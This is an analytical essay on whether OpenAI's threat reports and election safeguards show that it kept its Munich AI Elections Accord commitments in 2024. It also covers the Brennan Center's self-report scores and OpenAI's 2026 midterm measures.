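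OpenAI's evidence has changed more than its scale. Its later reports give view counts more often and draw on operators' internal documents. In October 2025, for example, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now the prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. OpenAI then looked for the posts and found that they had attracted very little interest, with only four views for the most popular YouTube video. But according to the user's report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, and OpenAI acknowledged that its evidence was probably incomplete.

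Paperwork like this can reveal operations that OpenAI would otherwise miss. But people who report to a boss have reason to exaggerate their success, so investigators need to check the paperwork against what appeared online, as OpenAI tried to do in the Takaichi case.

In 2026 X said it had found Chinese bots turning Americans against AI data centers. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reported that Linvill tracked down at least 59 of the accounts and found no engagement. He called the episode a "non-story". That June OpenAI had described a similar Chinese campaign in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. Linvill checked the accounts X had reported, so his finding doesn't settle the reach of the campaign OpenAI described. But the episode is a reminder that companies may have reasons not only to downplay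 a foreign operation but also to exaggerate it, especially when it attacks something they want to build.

Fish Food best explains the low numbers of 2024. One of its users generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The one on an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while the one on an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. This seems right, though six tweets are a small sample. It also suggests that A2Z, whose X accounts typically had about 20 followers, failed mainly because it had no way to reach people. Its failure is weak evidence of what the same text could have done on popular accounts.

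OpenAI called the October report a "snapshot" of its understanding at the time, and the report's finding on reach applies to the models and operators of 2024.

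## Which pledges the report helps to show were kept

OpenAI only gradually came to present its threat reports as a way of keeping the Munich accord, as a senator, the accord's website and the Brennan Center each gave it a chance to explain what it had done about its promises.

### How threat reports became evidence

On 14 May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories to ask about their progress. Makanju (2024) replied for OpenAI on 29 May. She described credentials for images, a tool for recognizing them, audio watermarks, links to official voting information and money for public education. She didn't mention influence operations, perhaps because OpenAI was saving that news for the report on five of them that it published the next day. But she also left out the February report on hacking groups, which was already public, so OpenAI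 probably saw the accord as being about fake media.

In the AI Elections Accord's September *Progress Update*, OpenAI gave one sentence to its threat reporting, saying that it had disrupted "several covert influence operations", shared threat intelligence with governments, civil society and industry, and published its findings. The sentence is in a paragraph about deceptive content, beside OpenAI's ban on impersonating officials and its refusals to make images of real people.

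OpenAI gave the subject more prominence after the American election. In its update of 8 November, it called the disruption of covert influence operations "a central part of our global elections work in 2024". In December the Brennan Center wrote to all 27 signatories of the Munich accord. OpenAI replied by copying most of the November update, including the mention of its October report, under a heading for the accord. This is the clearest case of OpenAI offering that report as evidence that it had kept the accord.

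By then, OpenAI had also narrowed its claim about reach from election-related operations in general to those related to the US election, though the claim now covered the period up to Election Day.

OpenAI has used the same work to support other promises. In its reply to the Center, it listed the February and August threat reports under a commitment to the White House about using AI to address "society's greatest challenges". In undated slides on a California Senate website, OpenAI states that it regularly takes down accounts associated with foreign influence operations, and links to the February report, which was about hackers. One piece of work can serve several promises, but OpenAI would probably have done this work without the accord.

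### What the October report adds to each commitment

The accord covers deceptive audio, images and video, whereas the October report mostly describes written comments and articles. On a strict reading, most of the report's cases are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI kept the accord, even when they concern elections. The investigators who found A2Z's fake commenters could plausibly also have found someone making fake recordings of a candidate. On this looser reading, the report is evidence of what OpenAI was able to do, but only indirect evidence of what it did about deceptive audio, images and video.

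The report helps most with **public transparency** (commitment 6). It is public and detailed, and it describes failures of detection as well as successes, since OpenAI credits outsiders with most of its leads. It also meets some of the critics' requests. Early in 2024, Larry Norden of the Brennan Center and the scholar David Evan Harris called for monthly reports from AI companies. According to CyberScoop, they also thought companies might disclose how many employees worked on elections, how American adversaries misused AI, and how much election content the companies had blocked. The October report covers adversaries well, but OpenAI published only four threat reports between February and October, not one a month.

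The commitments on **detection and response** (3 and 4) apply to a company's own distribution platforms. OpenAI's closest equivalent in 2024 was its GPT store, where people could share custom versions of ChatGPT and, as Makanju pointed out, report violations. The October report instead covers accounts that used ChatGPT to write material for other companies' platforms. It shows that OpenAI investigated and banned these accounts, and A2Z's silence after its ban suggests that a ban could do real damage to an operation. The report is therefore better evidence that OpenAI served the purpose of these commitments than that it met their exact terms.

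The report also gives some evidence that OpenAI kept its pledge on **sharing with industry** (5), because OpenAI and Meta each used the other's findings. Outsiders can't tell how often or how quickly OpenAI passes on such leads. In August 2024, *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024) quoted Warner as "deeply concerned" that the companies had no robust and standardized way to share information. A few successful exchanges don't show that such a system exists.

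As evidence of **engagement with outside experts** (7), the report shows that OpenAI acted on Clemson's research in Rwanda. Makanju's letter is better evidence because she described roundtables with civil society groups and academics, and meetings with policymakers and election officials in Europe, India, South Korea and Mexico.

The report adds almost nothing on the other three commitments:

- **Provenance technology** (1). OpenAI's evidence is the image credentials, audio watermarks and image classifier that Makanju described.
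- **Model risk assessment** (2). This means testing how easily a model can produce a convincing fake. A threat report describes what some users did after release, which can suggest what to test but can't replace the test.
- **Public education** (8). OpenAI's main evidence is a $2 million fund with Microsoft, which paid for work such as AI training for older Americans and for election authorities.

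The report matches the pledge in OpenAI's own January post much more closely, because OpenAI promised there to work against influence operations and didn't limit that promise to fake media. The case studies are direct evidence that it did this work, though they are better evidence that it stopped operations than that it anticipated them.

The most useful figure on the deepfake promise came in the November update. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz in the month before Election Day. The figure bears directly on the accord's target, but OpenAI didn't say how many such requests succeeded. The total also presumably includes requests for harmless, fanciful pictures as well as attempts to fake an event such as Trump's arrest, so a refusal didn't necessarily prevent a deception.

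The figures on voting information have a similar gap. OpenAI said about a million ChatGPT responses that month directed people to CanIVote.org, but it did not say how many questions about voting ChatGPT answered without doing so. The omission matters because a January 2024 study by the AI Democracy Projects, a nonprofit, had found that GPT-4 and four rival models regularly gave wrong answers about elections and voting.

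### The Brennan Center's scores

In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (February 2025), published a year after the signing, the Brennan Center tried to work out which companies had kept the accord. It relied on the answers companies had given to Warner, on the accord's website and to the Center itself. Its analysts rated every answer against all eight commitments, then gave each company a composite of its best rating on each.

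OpenAI's composite was "met" on all eight. The separate ratings, from the Brennan Center's scoring sheet, are less flattering.

| Commitment | Letter to Warner | Progress update | Reply to the Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Provenance technology | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Model risk assessment | Not met | Not met | Met |
| 3. Detection | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| 4. Response | Met | Met | Partly met |
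| 5. Sharing with industry | Met | Partly met | Met |
| 6. Public transparency | Partly met | Met | Met |
| 7. Engagement with experts | Met | Met | Met |
| 8. Public education | Met | Met | Met |

None of OpenAI's answers earned full marks on its own. OpenAI received full marks overall because it was one of only six companies that took all three opportunities to answer, and a weak answer didn't count against it if another was better.

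Threat reporting helped OpenAI's rating most on the transparency pledge. The analysts marked down the letter to Warner for giving no details of removals of deceptive AI election content or of how OpenAI was addressing it. They rated the progress update "met", listing as evidence that OpenAI had published its disruptions of covert operations and shared threat intelligence. But those disruptions mostly involved text, so they didn't supply the details that the analysts had found missing in May. The October report can't have caused the improvement, because it came out after the progress update. When OpenAI cited the report in its reply to the Center, its composite score on transparency could not rise any further.

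The improvement on detection is odder, because neither piece of evidence the analysts listed for the reply to the Center is a way of finding fakes that are already circulating. They listed a process for disclosing sensitive vulnerabilities and the automatic rejection of forbidden prompts. The October report would have been somewhat better evidence, but they didn't list it under detection.

OpenAI's rating on risk assessment rose from "not met" to "met" because it described its red-teaming (deliberately trying to get a model to misbehave). It named two outside testers, METR and Apollo Research. None of the evidence listed was specifically about election fakes. Meta had also cited extensive red-teaming, but was rated only "partly met" because it gave no examples involving deceptive election content. OpenAI gave more detail, but the analysts seem to have held Meta to a stricter standard.

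The bigger limitation is that the scores measure what companies wrote. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) says in its appendix that the analysts assumed good faith and didn't use outside information to check any claim. To be scored "met", a company had to claim specific actions across the full breadth of a commitment, generally covering most of the examples in the accord. So "met on all eight" means that, for every commitment, OpenAI had at least once given an account that the analysts considered full enough. The Center's label, "commitment met per self-report", is accurate, and anyone who quotes the score should include "per self-report".

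Citing the score as independent confirmation of the October report would therefore be circular, because the Center recorded OpenAI's own statement that it had disrupted influence operations and added no new evidence.

### Whether the safeguards kept reach low

The most favorable outside assessment came from the legal scholar Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, an article for Lawfare, a site on law and national security. He argued that AI companies' voluntary measures had helped to protect the 2024 elections, and singled out OpenAI and Anthropic for their checks on misuse. For OpenAI he listed its January post, its internal detection tools, its referrals to reliable information and its threat reports. He acknowledged that officials had complained about false information from chatbots, and that deepfakes had spread anyway, some of them from Russia.

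His evidence that malicious users had "marginal to no success" comes from the companies' own reports, which the Brennan Center and Warner were unwilling to rely on. The Center objected that the accord had no agreed metrics and gave outsiders no way to audit the companies' claims. When Warner reviewed the companies' first replies in August 2024, he found a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" on enforcement. The October report provided some of the missing specifics, at least about individual cases.

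Frazier and the Center disagree less about what to do next. Frazier wanted lawmakers to require the measures that had worked, because a future chief executive might drop them. Frazier also suggested requiring companies to give public authorities timely reports on massive interference efforts. The Center wanted enforceable rules too, and proposed that any future accord include independent audits funded from a common pool.

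Frazier's argument depends on a causal link between the safeguards and the low reach, which the October report doesn't establish. Most of its engagement figures are for posts that operators made while they still had access to OpenAI's models. A2Z had failed to attract followers before OpenAI banned it, so the ban can't explain that failure. A ban can only prevent later success. OpenAI's ban may have done so for Zero Zeno's posts about India, but nobody can know what those posts would have achieved.

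The American network that Clemson researchers found is a rough comparison, because it got little engagement even after its operators switched to a less restricted model. It is only one network, but it suggests that fake accounts without a real following do badly whether or not an AI company interferes.

Even if OpenAI's bans helped, it would be hard to credit the accord for them, because OpenAI had made its own promise on influence operations and published its first threat report before the signing. In its reply to the Brennan Center, OpenAI said it had disrupted such operations "since July 2023".

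The accord might deserve more credit for limiting deepfakes, because refusing a quarter of a million image requests at least inconveniences people. But they could turn to other image generators, and some harmful fakes appeared anyway. In March 2026 letters to technology companies, Warner (2026) recalled that Russian actors had used manipulated media against a vice-presidential candidate in 2024. He thought that this and the Biden robocall had largely failed to affect the elections. OpenAI's refusals can't explain why fakes that people made and spread had so little effect.

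### What OpenAI promised for the 2026 midterms

The accord's commitments ran only through 2024. In May 2026, OpenAI made new promises for the American midterms of 3 November in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). It was firmer about threat reports than it had been in January 2024, writing that it had published its findings regularly since February 2024 and "will continue to do so". It kept that promise before the vote by publishing reports in June, August and October.

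The October 2026 report also showed that an operation could achieve much more than A2Z had. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to try to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Linvill said the stories read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them.

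OpenAI also added an invisible watermark called SynthID, which can survive a screenshot, to its images alongside the C2PA credentials. It previewed a public tool that lets anyone check whether a picture came from OpenAI, whereas in 2024 only selected testers could use its image classifier. Bernard (2026) noted in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that a determined person can still strip out these signals. In an update on 20 October, OpenAI said that requests for images of election interference would now produce cartoons instead of realistic pictures.

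OpenAI became more permissive about campaigning. In January 2024 it barred applications for political campaigning and lobbying. In 2026 it prohibited "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but allowed campaigns to use its tools for briefings, everyday writing and translation. It didn't accept political advertising.

Warner's March 2026 letters, whose recipients included Adobe and Anthropic, set a different test. He asked AI developers to:

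- attach provenance signals to media, including prominent visible watermarks, and require the same of companies that resell their tools
- share detection methods with platforms, other developers and trustworthy news organizations
- set up rapid-response channels through which journalists and civil society groups could check suspicious media
- give victims of impersonation a way to report it, look for impersonation campaigns and warn the people targeted

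OpenAI's watermarks and checking tool partly meet Warner's requests on provenance and detection. Its election post doesn't mention a rapid-response channel or warning victims of impersonation. Warner didn't ask developers for reports on covert influence operations, so even a good threat report would at most partly meet one of his requests, the one about finding impersonation campaigns.

Image safeguards have one big advantage over threat reports as evidence because outsiders can test them. In October 2026, Ahmed and Doyle repeated the Brennan Center's spring tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, 2026). Ahmed also reported that most of the chatbots the Center tested couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

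In the last days before the vote, OpenAI opened what news outlets called a "war room". Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*, wrote that it was meant to prevent OpenAI's models from going rogue or being used in violation of the company's terms. WPXI's *OpenAI launches election war room* (2026) added that the room would monitor misinformation and support voters. But sources told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, that the federal government was working less closely with states and industry than before.

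On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* linked the video to Russia and reported that AI tools from Google and Microsoft had repeated its claims. Both companies had signed the Munich accord.
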